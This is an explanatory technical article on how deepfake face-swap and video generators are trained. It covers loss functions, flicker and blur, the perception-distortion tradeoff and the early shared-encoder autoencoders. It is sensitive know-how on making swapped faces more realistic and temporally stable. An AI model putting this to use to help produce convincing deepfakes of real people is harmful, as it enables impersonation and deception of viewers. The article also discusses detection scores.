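# Temporal coherence and visual fidelity in deepfake video: why they are hard, and the loss functions used to reach them

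## Deepfake video and the loss functions that train it

Deepfakes are images, recordings or videos that have been made or altered with artificial intelligence and could pass for real. The word combines "deep learning" and "fake" and dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user and members of a forum there shared videos in which they had put celebrities' faces on other people's bodies. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) defines a deepfake as media that is believable enough to mislead people about who did what, when or where, and in which AI did a material part of the work.

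*Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) divides video deepfakes into three main kinds by whether the maker manipulates the identity, the facial movement or the whole picture. Face swapping changes the identity by putting one person's face (the source face) into existing footage (the target video). Reenactment keeps the identity but animates the person's face with somebody else's expressions and head movements. Lip-syncing is a narrower form of reenactment that changes only the mouth region to fit a new soundtrack. Fully synthetic video needs no footage of the event because a generator produces every pixel from a written description or a single first image.

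A face swap should transfer the identity of the source face while preserving everything else in the target video, including head pose, expression, lighting and background. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, call these aims "intrinsically competing objectives". They give the extreme case of a program that returns the target face unchanged, which would preserve pose and expression perfectly but transfer no identity.

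Each frame of a deepfake video needs visual fidelity, meaning detail in skin, teeth, hair and eyes that matches real footage. The sequence also needs temporal coherence, which Gazis and colleagues describe as agreement between neighbouring frames in facial geometry, lighting, lip motion, eye movement and background. Viewers see flicker when detail changes between frames without a cause in the scene.

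### How a network learns from a loss

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. At the start of training these are usually random, so the output is worthless. A loss function measures the output's error as a single number. The training program works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower that number, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, thousands of times on fresh examples. In *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016) used 40,000 steps, with four images per step, to train a network that repaints photographs in the style of a given picture.

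The loss function defines what counts as a mistake. If it gives smeared teeth and sharp teeth the same value, gradient descent will not favour the sharp ones.

### Four losses for a single image

The simplest is the **reconstruction loss**, which compares the output image $\hat y$ with the true image $y$ pixel by pixel:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \frac{1}{CHW}\,\lVert \hat y - y \rVert_2^2$$

Here $C$ is the number of colour channels, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width, so the formula is the average squared difference. Some systems use absolute differences instead. The loss measures how closely colour and brightness match at each position, but not how the image looks as a whole. Johnson and colleagues point out that two identical pictures, one shifted by a single pixel, look alike to a person but differ greatly under this loss. Squared error also pulls uncertain detail towards an average,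 which makes the image blurry.

Face swapping poses an extra problem because there is usually no true image of one person's face with another person's expression in the same scene. *FaceShifter* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2019), a widely used swapping method, applies the reconstruction loss only when the source and target are the same image, since that image is then the correct output. It sets the loss to zero for every other pair. *Region-Aware Face Swapping* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does the same, and uses same-image pairs for one in five of its training examples.

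The **perceptual loss** replaces pixels with features, the intermediate results of a second network that has already learned to classify photographs and that stays fixed from then on:

$$\mathcal{L}_{perc} = \frac{1}{C_jH_jW_j}\,\lVert \phi_j(\hat y) - \phi_j(y) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the output of that network's $j$-th layer, with dimensions $C_j$, $H_j$ and $W_j$. The loss is low when the generated image has the same visual structure as the true image, even if individual pixels differ. The choice of layer determines which differences affect the loss. When Johnson and colleagues searched for images that matched a photograph's features, matching early layers gave results that looked almost identical to the original, while matching higher layers kept content and layout but lost colour, texture and exact shape.

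An **adversarial loss** needs no true image for comparison. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and outputs the probability that it is real:

$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log D(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big]$$

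The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, over real images in the first term and over generated ones in the second. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise the sum and adjusting the generator to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to police and counterfeiters, each improving in response to the other. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the crude fakes so confidently that the second term becomes nearly flat and gives the generator little gradient to learn from. They therefore had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same end point but provides a stronger signal at the start.

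The adversarial loss rewards anything that makes an image hard to tell from real ones, including fine texture. It doesn't measure whether the image shows the right person or scene, and it can fail to penalize a lack of variety. If the generator is trained too much relative to its discriminator, it may collapse into producing nearly the same image from many different inputs.

For the right person, face-swapping systems turn to an **identity loss**. A face-recognition network $R$ converts a face into a list of numbers, an identity code, and photographs of the same person yield similar codes. With $s$ for the source face, the loss is

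$$\mathcal{L}_{id} = 1 - \cos\big(R(\hat y), R(s)\big), \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The loss is 0 when the two codes point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. It rewards a face that the recognition network would match to the source person, but it does not measure expression, sharpness or anything else the code leaves out. Xu and colleagues observe that the code also carries unwanted traces of the source photograph's lighting, hairstyle and background. They note that systems that feed the code into their generator can pass these traces on to the result, and give a white-haired source as one example.

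### Adding the losses together

Since every one of these losses has a gap, designers add several, each multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that they choose:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \lambda_i \mathcal{L}_i$$

FaceShifter uses the sum $\mathcal{L}_{adv} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{att} + 5\,\mathcal{L}_{id} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{rec}$. The attribute loss $\mathcal{L}_{att}$ compares feature maps of the output with those of the target image at eight levels of detail, to preserve the target's pose, expression and lighting. Xu and colleagues gave the identity loss a weight of 0.15, the reconstruction loss 1 and the perceptual loss 0.8. They added no adversarial loss and generated their images with StyleGAN2, which had already been trained adversarially and which they left unchanged.

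The weights matter relative to one another within a single sum. A heavier identity weight pushes the output towards the source face, and heavier attribute or reconstruction weights push it back towards the target image. These figures don't show that the first team cared more about identity, because the losses have different scales. Even the two reconstruction losses differ, since Li, Bao and colleagues square the distance and Xu and colleagues do not.

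### Optical flow and the warping loss

None of the four losses, applied to one frame at a time, registers flicker. To compare two frames fairly, a program must first allow for movement, because a cheek that moves two pixels to the left should take its freckles along. Optical flow supplies the correction. For each pixel position $p$ in frame $n$, the flow $f_n(p)$ estimates how far away the same point lay in frame $n-1$. With it one can rebuild the previous frame in the current frame's layout, a step known as warping, which *Perceptual Distortion for Overfitted Video Coding* (2026) writes in essentially this form:

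$$\tilde y_{n-1}(p) = \hat y_{n-1}\big(p + f_n(p)\big)$$

If the flow points between pixels, the program blends the nearest ones. The **warping loss** adds up what still differs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{warp} = \sum_{n}\sum_{p} M_n(p)\,\lVert \hat y_n(p) - \tilde y_{n-1}(p) \rVert_1$$

This version comes from *Learning Blind Video Temporal Consistency* (Lai et al., 2018), which aimed to reduce flicker in videos that an image program had recoloured or restyled frame by frame. The mask $M_n$ lowers the weight of pixels where the comparison makes no sense, such as a patch of skin that a moving hand has just uncovered. The paper computes it from the original, unprocessed frames $I$ as $M_n = \exp(-50\,\lVert I_n - \tilde I_{n-1}\rVert_2^2)$. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a mismatch of 0.1 in the original frames gives a pixel a weight of about 0.61, and a mismatch of 0.3 gives it a weight of about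 0.01.

Even if neighbouring frames agree closely, a video can still drift slowly as small differences add up. Lai and colleagues therefore added a second term that compares each frame with the first. They applied it over at most ten frames, which is 0.4 seconds of video at 25 frames per second.

The warping loss is low when detail moves with the surface it belongs to, but it does not measure how much detail there is. A badly blurred video changes little from frame to frame, so it also scores well. Lai and colleagues countered this with a perceptual loss that kept the output close to the input, which flickered but was sharp. They found that the ratio between the two losses' weights controlled the balance between steadiness and similarity to the input, so the training objective itself trades coherence against fidelity.

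Real scenes also change in ways that optical flow does not explain, as when a shadow crosses a face, and the plain warping loss penalises those changes. *Perceptual Distortion for Overfitted Video Coding* avoids this by warping and comparing the errors (output minus true frame) instead of the frames themselves. This requires the true frames, which are available in video compression but usually not in face swapping.

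### Three families of generator

An **autoencoder** consists of an encoder $f$, which compresses an image into a much shorter code called the latent, and a decoder $g$, which rebuilds the image from it. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes the basic form, in which training minimises the reconstruction loss between an image $y$ and $g(f(y))$. The latent is too short to store every pixel, so the encoder must keep the information most useful for rebuilding the image. Decoding a random latent often produces nonsense. The variational autoencoder adds a penalty that keeps the latents close to a standard normal distribution, so that random latents drawn from it decode into plausible images. Early face-swapping methods pasted pixels or fitted 3D models of the face, as Li, Bao and colleagues recount. The original deepfake technique used an autoencoder, and many current video generators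 still use one to compress video before another network does the generating.

A **generative adversarial network** (GAN) is a generator trained with an adversarial loss. It produces an image in a single pass, and the discriminator is no longer needed after training. The original GAN generator takes only random noise as input. Face swapping requires more information, so the generator in FaceShifter receives the identity code of the source face and feature maps of the target image. The main difficulty is training, because the generator and discriminator have to improve at a similar pace.

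A **diffusion model** starts from pure noise and turns it into an image or video in many small steps. Among the ways to train one is flow matching, which *StocBench* (2026) credits to a 2023 paper by Lipman and colleagues. Take a clean video $x_1$, draw noise $x_0$ of the same size, pick a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

At time 0.3 the mixture is 70 per cent noise and 30 per cent video. The straight line from noise to video has the constant direction $x_1 - x_0$. The network $v_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, receives only the mixture and the time, and has to predict that direction. In the notation of *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026), the loss is

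$$\mathcal{L}_{FM} = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,x_1}\Big[\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t) - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2\Big]$$

To generate a video, the program starts with fresh noise at time 0. It uses the network to compute a direction, moves a short distance in that direction, and repeats these two steps until time 1. The network can also take a text prompt, a source face or a target video as input. Older diffusion papers often count time the other way, from clean data to noise, and train the network to predict the noise.

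Flow matching also uses a squared-error loss, and many clean videos could produce the same noisy mixture. The prediction with the lowest loss is therefore the average of all the directions compatible with that mixture, as *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) states in its summary of the method. At time 0, the mixture is pure noise, so this average points to the mean of the training set. Later mixtures are compatible with fewer videos, so the direction becomes more specific.

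### Scores for finished videos

Researchers compare finished systems using scores, some of which reuse the networks behind the losses. **Identity similarity** is the cosine from the identity loss, $\cos(R(\hat y), R(s))$, averaged over many swaps; higher is better. If the same recognition network was used in training, a high score may show only that the system learned to match that network's codes. *FSGANv2* (2022) guarded against this by evaluating with a different network from the one in its loss, trained on different data.

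Li, Wang and colleagues measured 14 swapping systems and found similarities from 0.25 to 0.73 under ordinary conditions. They also measured pose error, the distance between the head poses of the swapped and the target face. Face-Adapter, a diffusion system, had the second-highest similarity at 0.66, but its pose error of 4.38 was about twice the 2.14 of SimSwap, a GAN with a similarity of 0.61. This fits the idea that the two aims compete, but the trade-off is not fixed, since the InsightFace system had the highest similarity and the second-lowest pose error.

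**Fréchet Inception Distance** (FID) judges realism across a whole set of images. Inception-v3, an image-classification network, converts every real and every generated image into a list of features. For each set one computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary together, and then the distance between the real set $r$ and the generated set $g$:

$$d = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

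$\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and 0 means that the two sets have the same statistics. Scores mean little outside the test set they were computed on. In the same benchmark, the score of a system called FaceDancer improved from 19.14 to 6.32 when the test moved to pairs that differed in pose, expression or lighting, although its swaps matched the right person less often on those pairs.

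**Fréchet Video Distance** (FVD) applies the same formula to clips. Its features come from I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions in YouTube videos, so they can in principle capture motion. However, *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (Allen, Doersch and colleagues, 2025) notes a bias towards the content of single frames. FVD compares collections of videos, so it cannot score a single clip. To do that, researchers sometimes average the warping error over pairs of frames.

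Detectors need a different measure, such as **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector scores each video by how suspicious it looks, and AUROC is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real video. Three fakes and three real videos make nine pairs; if the fake scores higher in eight of them, the AUROC is 89 per cent. Guessing gives 50 per cent. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a detector with a high AUROC can still flag many genuine videos if its operator sets the alarm threshold too low.

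## Why generated faces blur and flicker

A face generator rarely receives enough information to determine every pixel. The source photograph may show a closed mouth while the person in the target video laughs, or a shadowed cheek that must appear in full light. The network must still generate the missing teeth and pores, and how they look depends on the training loss.

### One skin detail in two frames

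Suppose a skin detail has a true value $y$ of +1 (a light spot) or −1 (a dark one) with equal chance, and the input does not reveal which. If the network outputs the number $a$, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\tfrac12(a+1)^2 = a^2+1$$

The lowest value is 1, at $a=0$. Zero is the average of the two possibilities, and it produces a smooth patch where every real face has a spot. A larger network or more training would not remove the blur, because it comes from missing information.

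A sharp output has to be +1 or −1. Choosing between them at random gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the expected error is 2. Always choosing +1 has the same expected error and gives every face an identical spot. Absolute differences do not solve the problem either. The expected absolute error is 1 for every output from −1 to +1, so a blurry output and a sharp guess have the same expected loss.

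If nothing moves between the first frame and a second, a network that outputs 0 in both frames is steady. A network that makes a new guess in each frame changes its output by 2 half the time, so the spot flickers, and the expected squared change is 2 when the true change is 0. Guessing once and keeping that guess for both frames removes the flicker without raising the error in either frame.

Holding becomes costly when new information arrives. If the second frame reveals the true value, perhaps because the light has improved, the held guess turns out to be wrong half the time. The network can correct it, which makes the spot jump from dark to light on an unchanged face, or keep it and stay wrong. A gradual fade between the two values would pass through 0 and blur on the way. For a detail that never really changes, the expected values are:

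| Output | Squared error, frame 1 | Squared error, frame 2 | Squared change between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur in both frames | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fresh guess in each frame | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One guess, held | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Blur, then the revealed truth | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guess, then the revealed truth | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Video compression shows the same pattern on real footage. In *Perceptual Distortion for Overfitted Video Coding*, a perceptual loss applied frame by frame made a lawn appear to move. The motion error between two of its frames fell from 17.4 pixels to 1.3 when the loss also aligned errors over time. The average reductions on two test sets were much smaller, at 12 and 8 per cent. Systems trained on squared error were mostly steadier, but they needed much more data to reach the same perceptual quality.

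One way to reduce flicker in a system trained frame by frame is to add a loss term that compares the change between consecutive output frames with the corresponding change in the original video. *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (2026) reports that this lowered the flicker score only slightly, from 4.280 to 4.249 over 30 clips.

Video can be made steadier without making individual frames less accurate. *Improving Temporal Consistency and Fidelity at Inference-time in Perceptual Video Restoration* (2025) repaired damaged video with a diffusion model built for single images, and steered it towards smoother change from frame to frame. Window frames and building edges wobbled less and repetitive textures "boiled" less, while the scores for individual frames stayed level. One would expect this when a model keeps the same guess across frames instead of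 making a new one for each frame.

### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Blau and Michaeli proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) that the conflict between accuracy and sharpness is general. They considered an algorithm that turns a damaged image into a restored version $\hat y$ of the original $y$. Its distortion is the average difference $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(y,\hat y)]$, where $\Delta$ can be squared error or any other measure of how much an output differs from its own original.

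Perceptual quality ignores the individual original. It depends on how closely the distribution of outputs, $p_{\hat y}$, matches the distribution of real images, $p_y$. Blau and Michaeli justify this definition with a test in which an observer sees either a real image or an output, with equal chance, and has to say which it is. The best possible observer succeeds with probability

$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, d_{TV}(p_y, p_{\hat y})$$

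Here $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For the skin detail, the observer's success rate is 100 per cent against the blurred output, because no real spot has the value 0. The rate is 75 per cent against a network that always chooses +1, and 50 per cent, the same as guessing, against one that chooses at random.

The tradeoff is then a function. For each permitted distortion $D$, it gives the smallest achievable distance between the distributions:

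$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat y\mid u}} d(p_y, p_{\hat y}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(y,\hat y)] \le D$$

Here $u$ is the damaged image, and the minimum is over every possible rule for turning $u$ into an output. Blau and Michaeli proved that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows, and that for most common choices of $d$ the curve is convex, so it is steepest where distortion is lowest. An algorithm that is already very accurate therefore has to give up a lot of realism to become slightly more accurate.

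For the skin detail, we can calculate the full trade-off between accuracy and realism. If the network makes a random sharp guess in a share $q$ of cases and outputs 0 in the rest, the expected squared error is $1+q$ and the observer's success rate is $1-q/2$. No other rule gives a lower error at the same success rate, so making the output more realistic raises the minimum error at a constant rate.

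The theorem covers every distortion measure, including the feature distances behind perceptual losses. Changing the loss can weaken the tradeoff but cannot eliminate it in general. Blau and Michaeli found the tradeoff milder for measures that capture the content of an image. An algorithm that is not on the curve can still improve in both distortion and perceptual quality, and the tradeoff disappears if the input fully determines the original.

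If $D_{\min}$ is the lowest achievable squared error, perfect perceptual quality never requires an error above $2D_{\min}$. An algorithm can achieve this quality with an error of $2D_{\min}$ by drawing its output at random from the images that could have produced the input, each in proportion to its probability. The true image and the drawn image then vary independently around the same average, and each contributes $D_{\min}$ to the expected squared distance between them. In the skin detail example, the blur has an error of 1 and the random guess has an error of 2, which is exactly the limit.

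The increase in error is often smaller. For a normally distributed detail seen through noise of equal variance, the estimate with the least squared error is half the observed value, which leaves too little contrast. Multiplying the observed value by about 0.71 instead restores the natural spread, and the squared error is only 1.17 times the minimum.

Adding an adversarial loss to a distortion loss is one way to trade accuracy for realism. Blau and Michaeli trained networks to clean up noisy images of handwritten digits with the sum $\mathcal{L}_{rec} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{adv}$. As they raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.3, the results became less blurry but also less accurate. They also compared 16 published programs for enlarging photographs fourfold, and none had both the lowest error and the best realism.

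*Fast Training-free Perceptual Image Compression* (2025) offers a rough check of the factor of two. Its method has a setting that, when raised, trades accuracy for realism. On photographs of bedrooms, the realism score (FID) improved until the squared error had about doubled, then began to level off.

### The temporal consistency dilemma

The factor of two applies to a signal that an algorithm can process all at once. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2023), in *Perceptual Kalman Filters*, asked what happens when a video arrives frame by frame and the output must look natural in motion as well. Their model describes the true state of the scene, $y_n$, and the observation of it, $u_n$, as

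$$y_n = A_n\,y_{n-1} + q_n, \qquad u_n = C_n\,y_n + r_n$$

The matrix $A_n$ carries the scene from one frame to the next, and $q_n$ is the random change that occurs naturally along the way. The matrix $C_n$ determines what the camera records, and $r_n$ is camera noise. Both random terms are Gaussian, meaning that they follow a normal distribution. The task is to produce outputs $\hat y_n$ with the least squared error under two conditions. The first is causality: each output may depend only on observations up to that moment and on earlier outputs. The second is perfect perceptual quality over time:

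$$p(\hat y_0,\dots,\hat y_T) = p(y_0,\dots,y_T)$$

This equation requires the whole output sequence to have the same statistics as real sequences, so the frames must look natural and follow one another naturally.

Without the perceptual condition, the best solution is the Kalman filter. It predicts the next state from its last estimate, then corrects that prediction using the difference between the predicted and actual observations. Because it minimises squared error, it averages over everything it cannot determine.

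The perceptual condition forces the output into the form

$$\hat y_n = A_n\,\hat y_{n-1} + J_n$$

where $J_n$ must have the same distribution as the natural change $q_n$ and be independent of all earlier outputs. Any correction has to go into $J_n$, so it can be no larger than the changes that real scenes show. Freirich and colleagues call the result the temporal consistency dilemma. They give the example of a car that a few noisy frames show either standing still or moving slowly. The output has to commit to one or the other. If later frames prove it wrong, an abrupt change of speed would look unnatural, so the filter may have to continue with a motion that the observations already contradict.

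Freirich and colleagues use the term "unutilized information" for information from the observations that the output does not yet reflect. Their fuller filter stores this information and uses it in later frames. A simpler version, the perceptual Kalman filter, discards it so that the solution can be calculated directly.

Their smallest example has the same structure as the held guess. A normally distributed number with variance 1 stays the same for two frames. The first observation contains no information about the number, and the second reveals it. Under causality alone, the error in the second frame can be 0. It can also be 0 under the perceptual condition alone, because the algorithm can use the second observation for both frames. Under both conditions, the first output has to be a random draw and the second has to repeat it, so the error in the second frame is 2.

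That breaks the factor of two, since no multiple of 0 reaches 2. Salehkalaibar, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Choice of Perception Loss Function for Learned Video Compression*, found the same division in compression, where the bound holds if each frame only has to look natural on its own but can fail if all the frames so far have to look natural jointly.

The cost depends on how much the scene changes by itself. Let the number in the two-frame example drift, with correlation $\rho$ between the frames. The natural change then has variance $1-\rho^2$, and the lowest possible error in the second frame works out at

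$$2 - 2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

The error is 0.27 when the correlation is 0.5, so the output can recover almost at once, but it rises to 1.72 when the correlation is 0.99, even though the second observation completely reveals the truth. Wrong guesses therefore last longest where the real scene changes least.

In *Perceptual Kalman Filters*, Freirich and colleagues simulated tracking an oscillating object from noisy measurements of its position over 256 time steps. Filters that made the whole sequence natural had larger errors than one that made each moment natural separately, and the gap widened as the correlation between time steps was strengthened. In the basic setting, discarding information from earlier measurements that the filter had not yet used raised the final error by about another 30 per cent.

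They also ran the filters on a video of waves on a lake. The filters received noisy greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels and reconstructed colour frames of 512 by 512. In one experiment, the observations stopped after frame 127. The ordinary Kalman filter's output slowly faded to a still, blurred average. The perceptual filter kept producing plausible waves, but its error grew faster than the ordinary filter's because the waves it generated didn't match the real ones.

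In the other lake experiment, the observations contained nothing until frame 512. Until then, the ordinary filter showed a static average, and the filter that treated frames separately produced flickering, randomly moving features. Both estimates jumped towards the truth as soon as usable observations arrived. The perceptual filter kept its motion smooth and approached the truth more slowly.

### Beyond the linear, causal model

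These results assume linear motion, Gaussian randomness and known matrices. Such a model fits waves on a lake well, but not a face that talks, blinks and turns. The model also lets a value drift through every point between +1 and −1, whereas a spot that is either light or dark has no natural states in between. It also requires a perfect match with natural statistics, although a viewer might overlook a slow correction. The measurements therefore do not carry over to deepfakes, but the dilemma does, because the skin detail produces it without any linear or Gaussian assumption.

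It also appears in neural networks trained on real footage. Salehkalaibar and colleagues compared a loss that scores each frame separately with one that scores all the frames so far jointly. When the first frame had the wrong colour tone, networks trained with the frame-by-frame loss could correct it in later frames. The joint loss gave better continuity but carried the wrong tone into later frames. The researchers call this effect error permanence.

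Salehkalaibar, Phan and colleagues (2025) proposed a compromise in *On Self-Adaptive Perception Loss Function for Sequential Lossy Compression*. Their loss measures whether the new output follows the previous outputs as the true new frame would. This preserves continuity if the earlier frames were good and permits a correction if they were poor. For the skin detail, the loss selects the jump, so a viewer would still see the spot change.

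A generator that produces a whole clip at once can use what the last frame reveals when it makes the first, so the light spot is light throughout, with no error and no jump. The whole clip then counts as a single signal, so the factor of two applies again, this time to the clip's total error. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) reports a matching result for compression. If a long run of independent samples must look natural as a whole, and the sender and receiver share no random numbers, the error is exactly twice the minimum.

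A model that can use later frames must still guess any detail that appears in no frame, such as teeth the source material never shows, but it can use the same guess throughout the clip. A live face swap has no later frames to use, and when a generator extends a long video piece by piece, the same dilemma arises at every join.

### Why faces are harder than waves

A deepfake has to match the statistics of one person's face, which leaves far less room for invention than generating any realistic face. Even sharp, plausible teeth can be wrong if they don't look like that person's. Viewers have looked at faces all their lives and may know the person on screen. In a video of water, any natural-looking wave will do, because nobody knows where a particular wave should be.

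Faces also combine details that hardly change with surroundings that change constantly. A tooth's shape or an iris's colour stays the same throughout the video, which is the high-correlation case where an early mistake is hardest to correct. Meanwhile, head turns, open mouths and new lighting keep exposing parts that the generator previously had to guess.

The regions that reveal a fake can be tiny, so an average over pixels gives them little weight. In an image of 512 by 512 pixels, an iris might cover 400 pixels, or 0.15 per cent. Getting every one of those pixels wrong by half the brightness range produces the same reconstruction loss as brightening the entire image by 2 per cent of the range. A viewer would probably notice the damaged eye but not the change in brightness. In their 2025 experiments, Salehkalaibar and colleagues found that the compression system DCVC-HEM lost details such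 as the pupils of the eyes after a heavily compressed first frame. Systems trained with their perception losses rendered those details better.

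## The first face-swapping autoencoders and their training data

The first deepfakes, in 2017, were made with two autoencoders that shared an encoder. Researchers have since moved on to other designs, but the original developers ran into blur and flicker early, and many of the losses they tried are still in use.

### One encoder, two decoders

The program starts from two sets of cropped face pictures, one of the source person and one of the person in the target video. Training a separate autoencoder on each set would not allow a swap because, as Alan Zucconi explains in *Understanding the Technology Behind DeepFakes* (2018), the two networks would develop incompatible codes. A number that represents an open mouth in one network's code might represent a turned head in the other's.

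The 2017 design therefore has a single encoder $f$ for both people and a separate decoder for each, $g_s$ for the source person and $g_t$ for the target person. During training, each decoder rebuilds its own person's pictures:

$$\hat y_s = g_s(f(y_s)), \qquad \hat y_t = g_t(f(y_t))$$

The reconstruction errors from both decoders adjust the encoder, so it has to find a description that suits both faces. To make the swap, the program encodes a frame of the target video and decodes it with the source person's decoder:

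$$\hat y = g_s(f(y_t))$$

The decoder $g_s$ was trained only on images of the source person, so it generates that person's face with the pose and expression given by the code. The program then blends this face into the frame and moves to the next frame.

Wilson, Shic and colleagues (2024), in *Towards mitigating uncann(eye)ness in face swaps via gaze-centric loss terms*, point out that training never involves a swap. No loss therefore measures the swapped face, and nothing forces the encoder to leave the target person's identity out of the code. *Deep Face Swapping via Cross-Identity Adversarial Training* describes the resulting swap as a face that resembles both people, and adds a discriminator that also evaluates swapped faces. Naruniec, Helminger and colleagues (2020), in *High-Resolution Neural Face Swapping for Visual Effects*, found a related effect in a system from Disney's research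 laboratory. The more of their first layers the decoders shared, the more the output looked like the target person.

A new source person needs a new decoder, because the source identity exists only in the decoder's parameters. An encoder trained on only two people may also encode a third face poorly. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) report in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that training each pair takes about one day on one graphics processor (GPU). Their first training group of 857 people allowed more than 360,000 pairings, which would have taken almost 1,000 GPU-years. They trained 6,683 pairs in 18 GPU-years, and matched people of similar appearance because those swaps tended to look better.

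### Changing the training images

An autoencoder can reach a low reconstruction loss by copying its input, and the code is not always short enough to prevent this. *swap face*, an online guide to the algorithm, describes a code of 512 maps of 8 by 8, or 32,768 numbers, whereas a 64 by 64 colour image has only 12,288.

Random warping makes copying a losing strategy. The program distorts each picture slightly, as if it were printed on rubber, and gives the distorted version to the encoder. The correct answer remains the undistorted picture. With $w$ for the random warp and $p$ for either person, the loss becomes

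$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \lVert g_p(f(w(y_p))) - y_p \rVert$$

An eye copied directly from the warped input would be in the wrong place, so the network has to recognise it as an eye and redraw it where it belongs on that person's face. The original developers told the guide's author that the swap works for the same reason, because the source person's autoencoder treats the target face as a warped source face and corrects it. They thought the swap might fail without warping, but the guide reports no experiment testing this.

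Colour changes can serve the same purpose. Tinting only the input stops the network from simply copying its colours, while tinting both the input and the target teaches the network to reproduce a wider range of lighting. Colour was a weakness of these systems because the two sets of pictures often come from different places. According to *Deepfake Detection* (2022), mismatched colours in the basic autoencoder design had to be corrected to make Celeb-DF, a dataset with 5,639 face swaps.

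A mirror flip is normally applied to both the input and the desired output, so it does not penalise copying the input to the output. It does make individual pictures harder to memorise, though, and it supplies a left-facing head for every right-facing one. But real faces are asymmetrical. A mole on the left cheek appears on the right in half the training images, and a target frame does not show the decoder which side is correct. Squared error then favours a faint mole on each cheek.

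No such change can add an expression that the source person never made on camera. Disney's team filmed volunteers for two to four minutes per sequence and trained one encoder with eight decoders on footage of six people, two of whom were filmed in two kinds of lighting. When the source footage contained no closed eyes or protruding tongue, this network reproduced them better than networks with two decoders, because it had learned what these expressions look like from the other people's faces. It also learned incidental features of the footage. One man had squinted in the sun, so the decoder trained on his outdoor pictures drew his eyes narrower than the one trained on his indoor pictures.

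### From pixel error to structural similarity

The first loss was a plain reconstruction loss on pixels. According to the face-swapping company Metaphysic, mean absolute error is one of the two usual losses in FaceSwap, the open-source project that continues the 2017 program. An error ten times larger counts ten times as much under this loss, but a hundred times as much under squared error. A few bad pictures in a collection of old film stills therefore affect training less when the loss is absolute error.

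The other usual loss comes from the **structural similarity index** (SSIM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004 as a measure of image quality. It slides a small window over both images and compares their mean brightness $\mu$, their contrast (the variance $\sigma^2$) and the covariance $\sigma_{y\hat y}$, which is high when the same places are light and dark in both:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(y,\hat y)=\frac{(2\mu_y\mu_{\hat y}+c_1)(2\sigma_{y\hat y}+c_2)}{(\mu_y^2+\mu_{\hat y}^2+c_1)(\sigma_y^2+\sigma_{\hat y}^2+c_2)}$$

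The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. The corresponding loss is the structural dissimilarity, $\mathcal{L}_{DSSIM} = (1-\mathrm{SSIM})/2$.

SSIM penalises lost texture much more heavily than a slight change in brightness, even when their squared errors are equal. For example, a patch of skin might have a mean brightness of 0.5 and a texture with a standard deviation of 0.05. An output with the right texture that is 0.05 too bright has a squared error of 0.0025, and so does an output with the right brightness and no texture. With the customary constants of 0.0001 and 0.0009, SSIM is 0.995 for the bright patch and 0.26 for the smooth one.

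It does not solve the problem of missing information. If the true texture is equally likely to be the exact reverse, with light and dark exchanged, a sharp guess scores 1 half the time and −0.69 the other half. The average is 0.15, which is worse than the smooth patch's 0.26, so the network still does best by blurring.

### faceswap-GAN and DeepFaceLab

An adversarial loss penalises a smooth patch that no real face would have. The faceswap-GAN project began on 23 December 2017, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. *DeeperForensics-1.0* (2020) describes the program as keeping the structure of the original and adding a pair of discriminators.

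In the project notes *faceswap gan*, the developer shaoanlu reported that the adversarial loss made the generated images sharper. A perceptual loss, which used features from the face-recognition network VGGFace, made the eyes look more natural and follow the gaze in the target video more closely. Raising the weight of this loss to 1 made training unstable, and shaoanlu was not satisfied with the smaller weights either. The evidence is a set of example pictures, and shaoanlu conceded that the plain autoencoder's output would have looked much better after longer training.

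A later version of the notes, *faceswap GAN*, describes an extra reconstruction loss and an edge loss around the eyes. The network also learned to predict a mask that marks where to keep the original frame, for instance where a hand covers the face.

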